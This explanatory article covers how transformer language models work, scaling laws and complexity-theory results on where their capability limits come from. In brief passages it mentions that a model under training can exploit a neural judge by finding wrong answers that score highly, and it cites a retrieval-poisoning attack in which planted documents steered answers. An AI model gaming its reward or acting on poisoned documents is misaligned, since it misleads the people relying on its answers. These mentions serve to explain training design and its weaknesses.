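# Would a ceiling on AI progress come from the transformer architecture, or from compute and data?

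## How a transformer language model works and is trained

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by running such a program repeatedly. The core of the program is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures the network's error and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

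A network's architecture is its fixed plan of operations. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer architecture as a system for machine translation at Google. Most state-of-the-art general-purpose AI models are now transformers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts. Some researchers expect this design to limit what AI can become, while others expect computing power or training text to run short first. Both positions depend on how the network processes a sentence and what its training requires.

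### From a sentence to the next token

Neural networks work on numbers, so software first cuts the text into pieces called tokens and gives each token a number. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, use the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie." The sentence has 36 tokens if each character is a token, but whole documents then become very long sequences. It has 7 if each word is a token, but the vocabulary must then be very large, and a word that never occurred in training has no token. In practice, models use fragments, so that common words stay whole and rare ones are split. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The numbers given to tokens are only labels. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and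 the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every word is one token, and that the model has the first six words, "My grandma makes the best apple", and must predict the seventh. The network looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that training has adjusted along with everything else. In the largest Llama 3 model the list has 16,384 entries. The original transformer then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself takes no account of word order. (Later models encode position in other ways.)

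Attention is the operation by which one position in the text draws information from others. The network multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices of parameters and so gets three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "apple", it takes the query at "apple" and computes its dot product with the key at each of the six positions: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means that the token at that position counts for much in the update. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share:

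output = Σₜ αₜvₜ, where αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d)

Here q is the query, kₜ and vₜ are the key and value at position t, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for "apple", 1 for "makes" and 0 for "best", and the other three words score so low that their shares are negligible. The exponentials of the three scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing by √d offsets the tendency of long vectors to give large dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would leave the softmax with very small gradients, which training relies on to adjust the model. A transformer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The main 2017 model runs 8 side by side, and the largest Llama 3 model runs 128.

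Next, a feed-forward block processes each position separately, multiplying its vector by one matrix, setting negative entries to zero (in the 2017 version) and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Information therefore passes between positions only during attention. One attention block and one feed-forward block make a layer, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. The 2017 translation model had six layers in each of its two halves; the largest Llama 3 model has 126. Designers choose the number of layers before training, and it stays the same however hard the question is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey of theoretical results, accordingly treats the number of layers as a constant while the length of the text varies.

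After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "apple" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.5 for "pie" and 0.1 for "tart". The program picks a token, often at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The parameters do not change during this loop. Many current models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each token of it requires another pass through all the layers.

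### Parallel training, serial writing

In a text-generating transformer, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a share of zero. With this masking, the output at "grandma" is the same whether or not "makes the best apple pie" follows. The whole text already exists during training, so the model can predict the next word after "My", after "My grandma", and so on in one pass, and the training program can check each prediction against the actual next word. Llama 3's main training phase used windows of about 8,000 tokens, so each window gave the model about 8,000 predictions to learn from in a single pass.

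The network must generate new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but the network must still compare each new token's query with every stored key.

Long texts take much more computation because the number of these query–key comparisons roughly quadruples when the text doubles in length. Six tokens need 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 comparisons in each head, a thousand tokens need about 500,000, and a million need about 500 billion.

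The quadratic growth of attention hardly matters for short texts, because most of the computation then goes to other operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the part of the computation per token that depends on text length is a small fraction of the total when the text has far fewer tokens than twelve times the length of the model's vectors. The largest Llama 3 model has vectors of 16,384 entries, which puts that threshold at about 200,000 tokens. By the paper's formula, attention over 8,000 tokens would add about 4% to the model's other computation, and attention over a million tokens would take five times as much computation as everything else together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, identifies this quadratic growth as the main obstacle to very long texts and chains of thought.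 DeepSeek kept the transformer but compressed the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. The company estimates that, at a million tokens, its V4-Pro model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for stored keys and values.

### Measuring error and cost

The usual measure of a language model's error is its cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss on the whole text is the average over positions. If the next token is "pie" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss there is 0.69. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 1 gives a loss of zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8.

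Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which expresses the same quantity in a form that is easier to picture. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Neither number directly measures whether a model can prove a theorem or repair a program, so Meta's researchers had to fit a separate curve from loss to test scores before they could forecast how Llama 3 would do on a benchmark.

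Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for it from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. On the way forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. The backward calculation, which works out how to shift each parameter, costs about twice as much again. The total is 6N per token, so

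C ≈ 6 × N × D

The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in Meta's report. Meta used 16,384 chips and recorded a speed of about 400 trillion operations per second on each, so this much computation would take about 67 days without interruption. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ in a table.

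In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward block consists of many parallel blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. N in the formula must therefore be the number of parameters used for one token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token. It was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 10²⁵ operations. This is about a quarter of the compute used to train Llama 3's largest model, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters.

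### The stages of training and use

The training described so far is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues documents but, according to Meta's report, does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers.

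Since 2024, another kind of training, reinforcement learning on outcomes, has become more important. The model writes out an attempt at a problem, a program scores the result, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a simple rule-based program extracts the final answer and compares it with the correct one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to this stage. Its rewards depended only on whether the answer and format were correct, and it learned from no human-written reasoning. DeepSeek also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because a model under training can find wrong answers that such a judge scores highly. Pre-training treats whatever a human author wrote as the correct output at every position,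 whereas reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards any chain of tokens that ends in the right answer.

Developers can also use more computation when someone runs the finished model, by letting it write a longer chain of thought or connecting it to tools. With tools, the model writes a search query or code, other software runs it, and the result goes into the text that the model reads next. DeepSeek's V4 models have several levels of reasoning effort. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, the small version, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, comes close to the large one on reasoning tasks when it runs at the highest level with a larger token budget, but it stays behind on tests of factual knowledge and on the hardest tasks that involve tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from these later stages and less from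 larger models alone.

### Architecture, objective, data and scale

Developers can change a model's architecture, training objective, data or scale without changing the others. BERT, a Google model, uses transformer layers but learns to restore blanked-out words from the text on both sides of the gap, rather than to predict the next token. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of an older architecture on next-token prediction. Llama 3 kept nearly the same architecture as Llama 2, while the training text grew from 1.8 to about 15 trillion tokens and the compute almost fiftyfold. Meta attributes the improvement mainly to better data and larger scale. When a present-day transformer fails at something, the cause may lie in any of the four, so the failure alone doesn't show that the architecture is at fault.

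The networks that the transformer replaced after 2017 were mostly recurrent. A recurrent model reads a text in order and keeps a state, a fixed-size block of numbers that it updates with each new token. Its memory use therefore does not grow with the text, and its computation grows only in proportion to length, but everything it will later need from the first page has to fit into that state. Training is also slow because each update has to wait for the previous one, whereas a transformer layer processes all positions in a number of successive steps that does not depend on length. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) lists a further weakness: the training signal used to adjust early steps tends to shrink or grow uncontrollably as it passes back through a long sequence, although long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the best-known recurrent design, reduced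 the problem. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger transformer in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and it beat the best earlier systems, including combinations of several models, by more than two points on the standard English–German translation test. The transformer's disadvantages are that its computation grows with the square of the text's length and that it applies a fixed number of layers per token, whereas a recurrent model's chain of updates lengthens with the text.

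## What a ceiling is, and how to tell where one comes from

A ceiling is a level of capability that a given kind of system cannot pass however much of a named resource its developers add. The resource must be named because a system can have a ceiling relative to one resource but not another. For example, a model that learns from a fixed set of text will stop improving at some point however many chips its developers buy, but it may improve again when they add more text. The transformer has drawbacks, such as its fixed number of layers and the quadratic growth of attention's computation with input length, but these are not necessarily ceilings.

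### Five kinds of limit

An expressivity limit is a function that no setting of a network's weights can compute. For example, a recurrent model with a fixed-size state cannot read a text of any length and repeat it word for word. Suppose its state holds a million bits, and so can take at most 2^1,000,000 different values. If texts are long enough, there are more possible texts than values, so at least two texts must leave the model in the same state. It will write the same copy for both, and at least one copy will be wrong. No training can change this, although a larger state increases the length at which copying must fail. A transformer avoids this particular limit because its store of keys and values grows with the text.

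A learnability limit means that suitable weights exist but training does not find them. A plain recurrent network could have weights that carry a fact from the first line of a long text to the last, but training often misses them because the error signal it relies on fades over long sequences. The LSTM partly fixed this by changing the architecture.

Under an efficiency limit, a capability is possible in principle but would take more resources than anyone has. For example, a transformer the size of the largest Llama 3 model could attend to 100 million tokens, but by Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention would then take about 500 times as much computation as the rest of the network.

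Other limits come from the objective, which is what training rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. Training on such scores will teach any network to guess. Deducting half a point for wrong answers would lower the average for guessing to −0.2 and reverse the incentive without changing the network.

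Limits that come from the data are the easiest to picture. Training text that ends in March doesn't contain the result of an election in May, and neither a larger network nor more passes over the same text can supply it.

### The two-sided test

From the outside, these limits can look alike: the model gives a wrong answer. Two questions help to find the cause:

1. With the architecture fixed, would more compute, or more data of the same kind, remove the limit?
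2. With compute, data and objective fixed, would another architecture remove it?

When more compute or data is the only remedy, the cause is a shortage. When a different architecture is the only remedy, the present one has a ceiling in the strict sense. The recurrent model's copying errors come close to this, because attention would fix them and more training text would not. Often either remedy would work, and the dispute is then about efficiency, since a better architecture might need a tenth of the compute for the same result. If neither would help, the cause lies in the objective, the kind of data or the task itself, as with predicting a fair coin toss, which no architecture can do.

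The answers depend on what counts as the architecture. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims to prove "an accuracy ceiling set by architecture alone". Guo argues that no amount of training helps past a critical depth of reasoning, which the thesis puts at between 19 and 31 for twelve transformers. Further training on worked solutions recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. But Guo calculates the ceiling from the number of layers and the width of the vectors, and developers can increase both and still have a transformer. If the proof holds, it establishes a limit on what training can do for a network of a given size, which is a weaker claim than a ceiling for transformers in general. Guo also reports that systems with tools outperform reasoning models on some software tasks, so anyone applying the test has to specify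 whether the model may use tools or write a chain of thought.

### A formula for the loss

For pre-training, a scaling law makes the test more exact. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

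L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The size term, A/N^α, shrinks towards zero as the model grows, and the data term, B/D^β, does the same as the training text grows. Their sum is the reducible loss. The constant E, the irreducible loss, would remain even with infinite parameters and data. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

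Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model the formula gives:

- size term: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 406.4 / 4,870 ≈ 0.083
- data term: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 410.7 / 2,520 ≈ 0.163
- total loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

If developers kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model ever larger, the size term would shrink toward zero but the data term would not change, so the loss would never fall below about 1.85. This is a ceiling on what increasing model size alone can achieve, and more text removes it. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text, which take a hundred times the compute, would bring the loss to about 1.81.

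These constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the coloured points in a published figure and refitted the formula, obtaining E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents in the paper had made the fit worse. The original constants implied that about 70 training tokens per parameter would make the best use of compute, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

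With the unrounded new constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, hardly different from before. But the reducible part falls from about 0.25 to 0.16, because the estimated floor is higher. Estimates of how much the model could still improve therefore depend heavily on the details of the fit.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers may train a small model for much longer because it takes less compute to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). "Compute" in the two-sided test can therefore mean the compute used to train a model or to run it, and an architecture that reduces one may not reduce the other.

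### Where the architecture could enter the formula

A different architecture could change the coefficients A and B, the exponents α and β, or the floor E.

With α at 0.34, halving the coefficient A would let a model, whatever its size, match one with 7.7 times as many parameters. Enough extra compute could make up for a worse coefficient.

A higher exponent helps more as models grow. At 0.34, each tenfold increase in parameters divides the size term by 2.2. At 0.5, the value that Hoffmann and colleagues cite from theory for two-layer networks, it would divide the term by 3.2. After four tenfold increases, the factors would be about 23 and 100. The disadvantage of an architecture with the lower exponent would keep growing, though it would have no absolute ceiling. Hoffmann and colleagues urge designers of future models and training methods to raise both exponents.

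Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, doubt that ordinary design changes can do this. They argue that general features of present models fix the exponents. The softmax makes the loss above its final level fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, and two further parts of the loss fall in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth. With the best balance of model size and data, the reducible loss falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it takes 64 times as much compute. In their account, changes to the attention mechanism or the training data mainly alter the coefficients. The formula fits several families of transformers well, but Liu and Gore present the general claim as a hypothesis and leave open whether other classes of model have better exponents.

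A measured gain from a new architecture could therefore be a proportional reduction in the compute needed or a change in the exponent, and experiments at a single scale cannot show which. The training objective can also change the formula. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to models that fill in a passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The best model size and the best amount of text still grow with compute at about the same rate, but the optimum uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as Chinchilla's recipe.

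The floor E is where a true architectural ceiling would appear, if it affected the loss at all. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the "entropy of natural text", the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. This interpretation assumes that transformers come arbitrarily close to the ideal predictor as they grow. Suppose instead that even an infinitely large transformer stayed a fixed amount δ above the ideal. The loss would then be

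L(N, D) = (entropy + δ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

and the fitted E would be the sum in brackets. Every model in the fit was a transformer, so the data cannot separate δ from the entropy. A lower E for another architecture, on the same text cut into the same tokens, would be evidence of such a gap.

The floor, E, varies with the text, so its values from separate studies aren't comparable. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives about 1.87 on C4, a collection of web pages. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) lists 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written text.

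Any value of E is also an extrapolation to infinity, which makes it weak evidence for a ceiling, because the formula can predict poorly over much shorter distances. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes the original Chinchilla runs well when the fit includes all of them. When the fit leaves out the larger runs, the formula predicts them poorly, and the errors grow with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula that, on one full set of runs, had about a third of the original formula's error when extrapolating to larger models, but was only slightly better than the original on the most distant runs.

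### Lower loss and greater capability

Even a reliable value of E would not be a limit on what a model can do. Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in test results. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens with about as much compute as Chinchilla. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 0.05 above Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

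An important failure can also barely change the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens depends on one of them, and the model's probability for that token drops from 0.5 to 0.01. The proof will nearly always fail, but the average loss rises by only 0.004. As Mohsin and colleagues note, a model can reach low perplexity by learning style, grammar and common storylines while getting facts wrong. An architecture could therefore have a serious ceiling on some kind of reasoning while its loss kept falling smoothly.

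Later training weakens the connection further. Reinforcement learning on outcomes does not reward matching human text, so the lowest achievable error in predicting that text does not set a minimum error rate in mathematics.

### Sorting five claimed limits

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that five problems will persist however far developers scale language models. The table shows the result of the two-sided test for each problem, assuming the paper is right about the causes.

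| Claimed limit | Causes named by Mohsin and colleagues | More compute or similar data, same architecture? | Another architecture, same compute and data? | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | Some questions defeat every computable model; facts are missing from training text; grading rewards guesses | No for the theorems; partly for rare facts | No | The task itself, data and objective |
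| Poor use of long texts | Distant tokens matter rarely in training; position signals fade; attention spreads thin; cost is quadratic | Partly | Yes for position signals, attention and cost; no for the training text | Architecture, efficiency and data |
| Unreliable reasoning | Training rewards likely text and correct final answers, not valid steps | No | No, if the objective stays the same | Objective |
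| Errors when using retrieved documents | Documents must fit a limited space; irrelevant passages attract attention; search can return bad documents | Partly, with more space | Partly, for distraction | Efficiency, architecture and the search system |
| Poor understanding of images | Models learn images through captions; text dominates training; details disappear when images become tokens | No for what captions omit | Partly, for lost detail | Data, objective and architecture |

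The paper's strongest mathematical support is for the limit on hallucination, but this limit has the least to do with the transformer because the theorems apply to any computable model. The limit on handling long texts has less mathematical support but is more closely tied to the transformer. One cause is that the softmax divides attention among all tokens. For one relevant token to keep half of the attention, its score must exceed the scores of N equally irrelevant tokens by ln N, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. A network whose scores have a fixed upper bound must therefore fail to do this once the text is long enough.

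Mohsin and colleagues conclude that fixing the reasoning problem requires "architectural shifts", but the main cause they give is the training objective. A recurrent model trained on the same objective would also be rewarded for writing plausible steps. Two of the remedies they describe, having the model write programs for other software to run and checking its claims separately, don't need a new kind of network.

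Some of the retrieval problems lie outside the network. The paper cites an attack in which planting five documents per question in a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Better document filtering would help against this attack regardless of which network reads the documents.

### A survey that combines the causes

Surveys of researchers have the same problem. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) describes a report that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. The report drew on a survey of 475 people, 67% of them in academia and 19% in companies. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly a system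 that matches people at most intellectual work.

Press reports differed on what this answer meant. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* treated it as doubt about language models. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* described it as doubt about adding computing power and data to current models.

"Current approaches" can include the transformer, next-token prediction, training on human text, and leaving the weights unchanged once a model is in use. A researcher who wanted to replace attention could answer "unlikely", and so could one who wanted to keep the transformer but train it differently. The question was whether more scale would be enough without changing any of these, not whether a different architecture would succeed with the same compute and data, so the 76% cannot be read as a judgment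 against the transformer.

The Decoder's report on the panel lists an equally mixed set of shortcomings, including long-term planning, continual learning and memory of particular episodes. Continual learning might need only a different training procedure, while lasting memory might need a new component in the network.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that expert surveys produce substantially different results depending on how the questions are framed, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI to be judged on.

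## What a transformer can compute, with and without written reasoning steps

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, offers a firmer argument for a ceiling than expert opinion does. Some problems seem to need more successive steps as the input grows, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Any given transformer that must answer without writing out intermediate steps should therefore fail on these problems when the input is long enough. Theorists have formalized this argument and worked out how far writing out intermediate steps can take a model past the limit.

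### Circuits, depth and three classes of problem

The proofs compare a transformer with a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and outputs 1 if there are at least a set number. With a threshold of three, it outputs 1 for the input 110011, which contains four 1s. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the calculation takes with enough processors.

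A single circuit handles inputs of only one length. Theorists therefore consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. Three classes of problem matter here, and each contains the one before it:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve at a depth that stays the same however long the input is. Their size may grow no faster than some power of n.
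- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to the logarithm of n.
- P contains every problem that an ordinary step-by-step algorithm can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with logarithmic precision that answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. Logarithmic precision means that each number inside the network has at most a constant multiple of log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the input. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. Numbers of this size can identify any position in the text, but one vector of them cannot hold all of a long text.

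The proof converts the network into a circuit layer by layer. To update one position, an attention head computes dot products, exponentials, a sum over all n positions and a division. A threshold circuit can add n short numbers at a depth that does not grow with n. The same calculation runs at all positions at once, so a whole layer becomes a circuit of constant depth. If that depth were 20, a model with 126 layers would become a circuit of depth 2,520, whether the text had a hundred tokens or a million.

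### Shuffling five objects

Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in positions 1 to 5, and a text lists a series of swaps. The task is to name the arrangement after n swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 3 turns ABCDE into CBADE. Swapping positions 3 and 5 then gives CBEDA, and swapping positions 2 and 4 gives CDEBA. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, show that ordinary tasks can contain the same problem, such as following a story in which five people trade coins, a Python program that swaps entries in a list, or a chess game whose record gives only the squares each piece leaves and enters.

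One person would track the current arrangement and update it n times. A team can work faster, because any two successive shuffles combine into a single shuffle. One member combines the first and second, another the third and fourth, and so on. Each round halves the list, so 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with log n, which places the problem in NC¹.

Nobody knows how to follow a list of shuffles of five objects in a constant number of rounds. David Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for NC¹, which means a simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into such a list. If constant-depth threshold circuits could follow the shuffles, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe that the two differ. If they do, transformers have an expressivity limit, because no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily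 long lists of shuffles in a single pass, whatever its weights.

Other tasks of this kind are easier. If a text describes someone flipping a light switch many times, the final position depends only on the number of flips, which threshold gates can count. With four objects, the order of the shuffles matters, but the problem can be split into a few stages within which order doesn't matter, so it stays in TC⁰. Five is the smallest number of objects for which the problem can't be split this way.

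### What the proof assumes

The argument assumes that the input can grow without limit, the number of layers stays fixed, precision is bounded, and TC⁰ differs from NC¹.

Real inputs do not grow without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window, the longest text that a model accepts. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their bound does not apply to short inputs, and they later calculated how short an input has to be. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer can follow n shuffles if it has

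4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers,

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 shuffles. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which ignores the rounding.) With 80 layers the number is 262,144, and with the 126 layers of the largest Llama 3 model it is about a billion. The theorem therefore does not stop a large model from following as many shuffles as would fit into its context window. Harder problems are another matter. Solving systems of linear equations is complete for P, and a depth that grows with log n is not enough for it unless every problem in P has a very fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt.

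Each model has a fixed number of layers, but developers can build a deeper one. Doubling the number of shuffles takes only four more layers. By the two-sided test, a larger transformer removes the limit at any chosen length, so the theorem puts a ceiling on each transformer but not on transformers as a family.

However, the extra size has to go into depth. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that a wider network, with longer vectors, stays in TC⁰ if its depth is fixed and its width grows no faster than a power of n. To test whether trained networks match the theory, they trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 shuffles. They used the 60 shuffles of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which are as hard as the full set of 120. For each network size, they recorded the longest list that the best model could track with at least 95% accuracy. At a width of 512,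 every 4.8 additional layers doubled this length, and the fitted line rises from about 23 shuffles with 6 layers to about 310 with 24. With 6 layers, doubling the width added only about 7 shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors with hundreds of trillions of entries to match the 24-layer one.

The theorem fails without its premise about precision, because earlier authors had proved that a transformer with infinitely precise numbers can carry out any computation that a computer can. Once the text is long enough, the premise allows more precision than real chips provide, since chips store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. With a fixed number of bits, as Merrill and colleagues point out, a transformer cannot even spread its attention evenly over an arbitrarily long text.

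The fourth premise is a conjecture, since nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers could provide evidence on this question. If a transformer were trained on a problem in P thought to lie outside TC⁰ and then solved harder instances perfectly, this would hint that the problem is in TC⁰ after all.

The theorem also concerns exact solutions, so by itself it leaves room for a model that is right on nearly every input.

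### The parallelism tradeoff

Little in this argument is specific to attention. TC⁰ is roughly the class of problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in constant time. Transformers fall into it because their designers wanted the network to process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore speculate that there is a "parallelism tradeoff", meaning that any architecture as parallel as the transformer should have similar limits. They also suggest that the limits might help by steering training towards functions that generalize well, but say they have no evidence for this.

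State-space models provide a test. These networks resemble recurrent ones, because they carry a state from token to token, and their supporters hoped that they would be better than transformers at following a changing situation. The update at token i is

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

where h is the state, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. An ordinary recurrent network also applies a non-linear function at each step, which forces it to compute the states in order. Without that function, software can expand the formula into a sum over all earlier inputs and compute every state in parallel.

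Merrill and colleagues proved that two state-space models, S4 and Mamba, stay within TC⁰, like the transformer. In S4 the matrix A is the same at every step, so the expanded sum needs only powers of one matrix. In Mamba A depends on the input but is diagonal, so the products reduce to products of ordinary numbers, whose order makes no difference. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute both. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) proves the limit for Mamba even when the number of bits of precision grows as a power of n, so more precise arithmetic doesn't help.

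In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, neither transformers nor these state-space models learned to compose arbitrarily long sequences of shuffles with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network learned to with one layer. A recurrent architecture can therefore remove the limit on a single pass, but it loses parallel training, which uses current chips efficiently.

Merrill and colleagues also tested a compromise in which A is a full matrix that depends on the input. One layer is then enough to follow the shuffles, and the model can still run in parallel about as much as other state-space models. The calculation can multiply the matrices in pairs, so the number of rounds grows with log n. Whether such a model would work well as a large language model was still an open question when they wrote.

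### What written steps add

The theorem covers a single pass, so it doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output, as Merrill and Sabharwal noted in 2022. Current models do this whenever they write a chain of thought. In the shuffling task, a model can write down the new arrangement after each shuffle. Each step then needs only the previous arrangement and the next shuffle, which is a small task for a single pass. The result goes back in at the first layer, so a chain of 1,000 tokens in a 126-layer model allows up to 126,000 successive layers of computation.

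The gain from written reasoning steps depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out most of the following cases in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | Problems within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC⁰ |
| Logarithmic | About 10 | Still at most TC⁰ |
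| Linear | 1,000 | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, including the shuffles |
| Quadratic | 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial (any fixed power of n) | 1,000,000,000 for n³ | Exactly P |
| Unbounded | No limit | Whatever a Turing machine can compute |

The 2023 paper did not rule out a slight gain from a logarithmic number of steps. The stricter result in the table comes from later work, which Merrill and Sabharwal restate in their 2025 paper.

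The larger gains rest on a proof that t written steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a fixed set of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one action of the machine, including the symbol written and the head's movement. To find the current symbol under the head, the transformer works out the head's position from its past movements, then uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote there.

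The proof assumes a slightly idealized transformer, with attention that can pick out exact matches and a more flexible version of the usual step that rescales vectors between layers. If the chain has no maximum length, the transformer can keep imitating the machine for as long as it runs, provided the context window and numerical precision grow with the chain.

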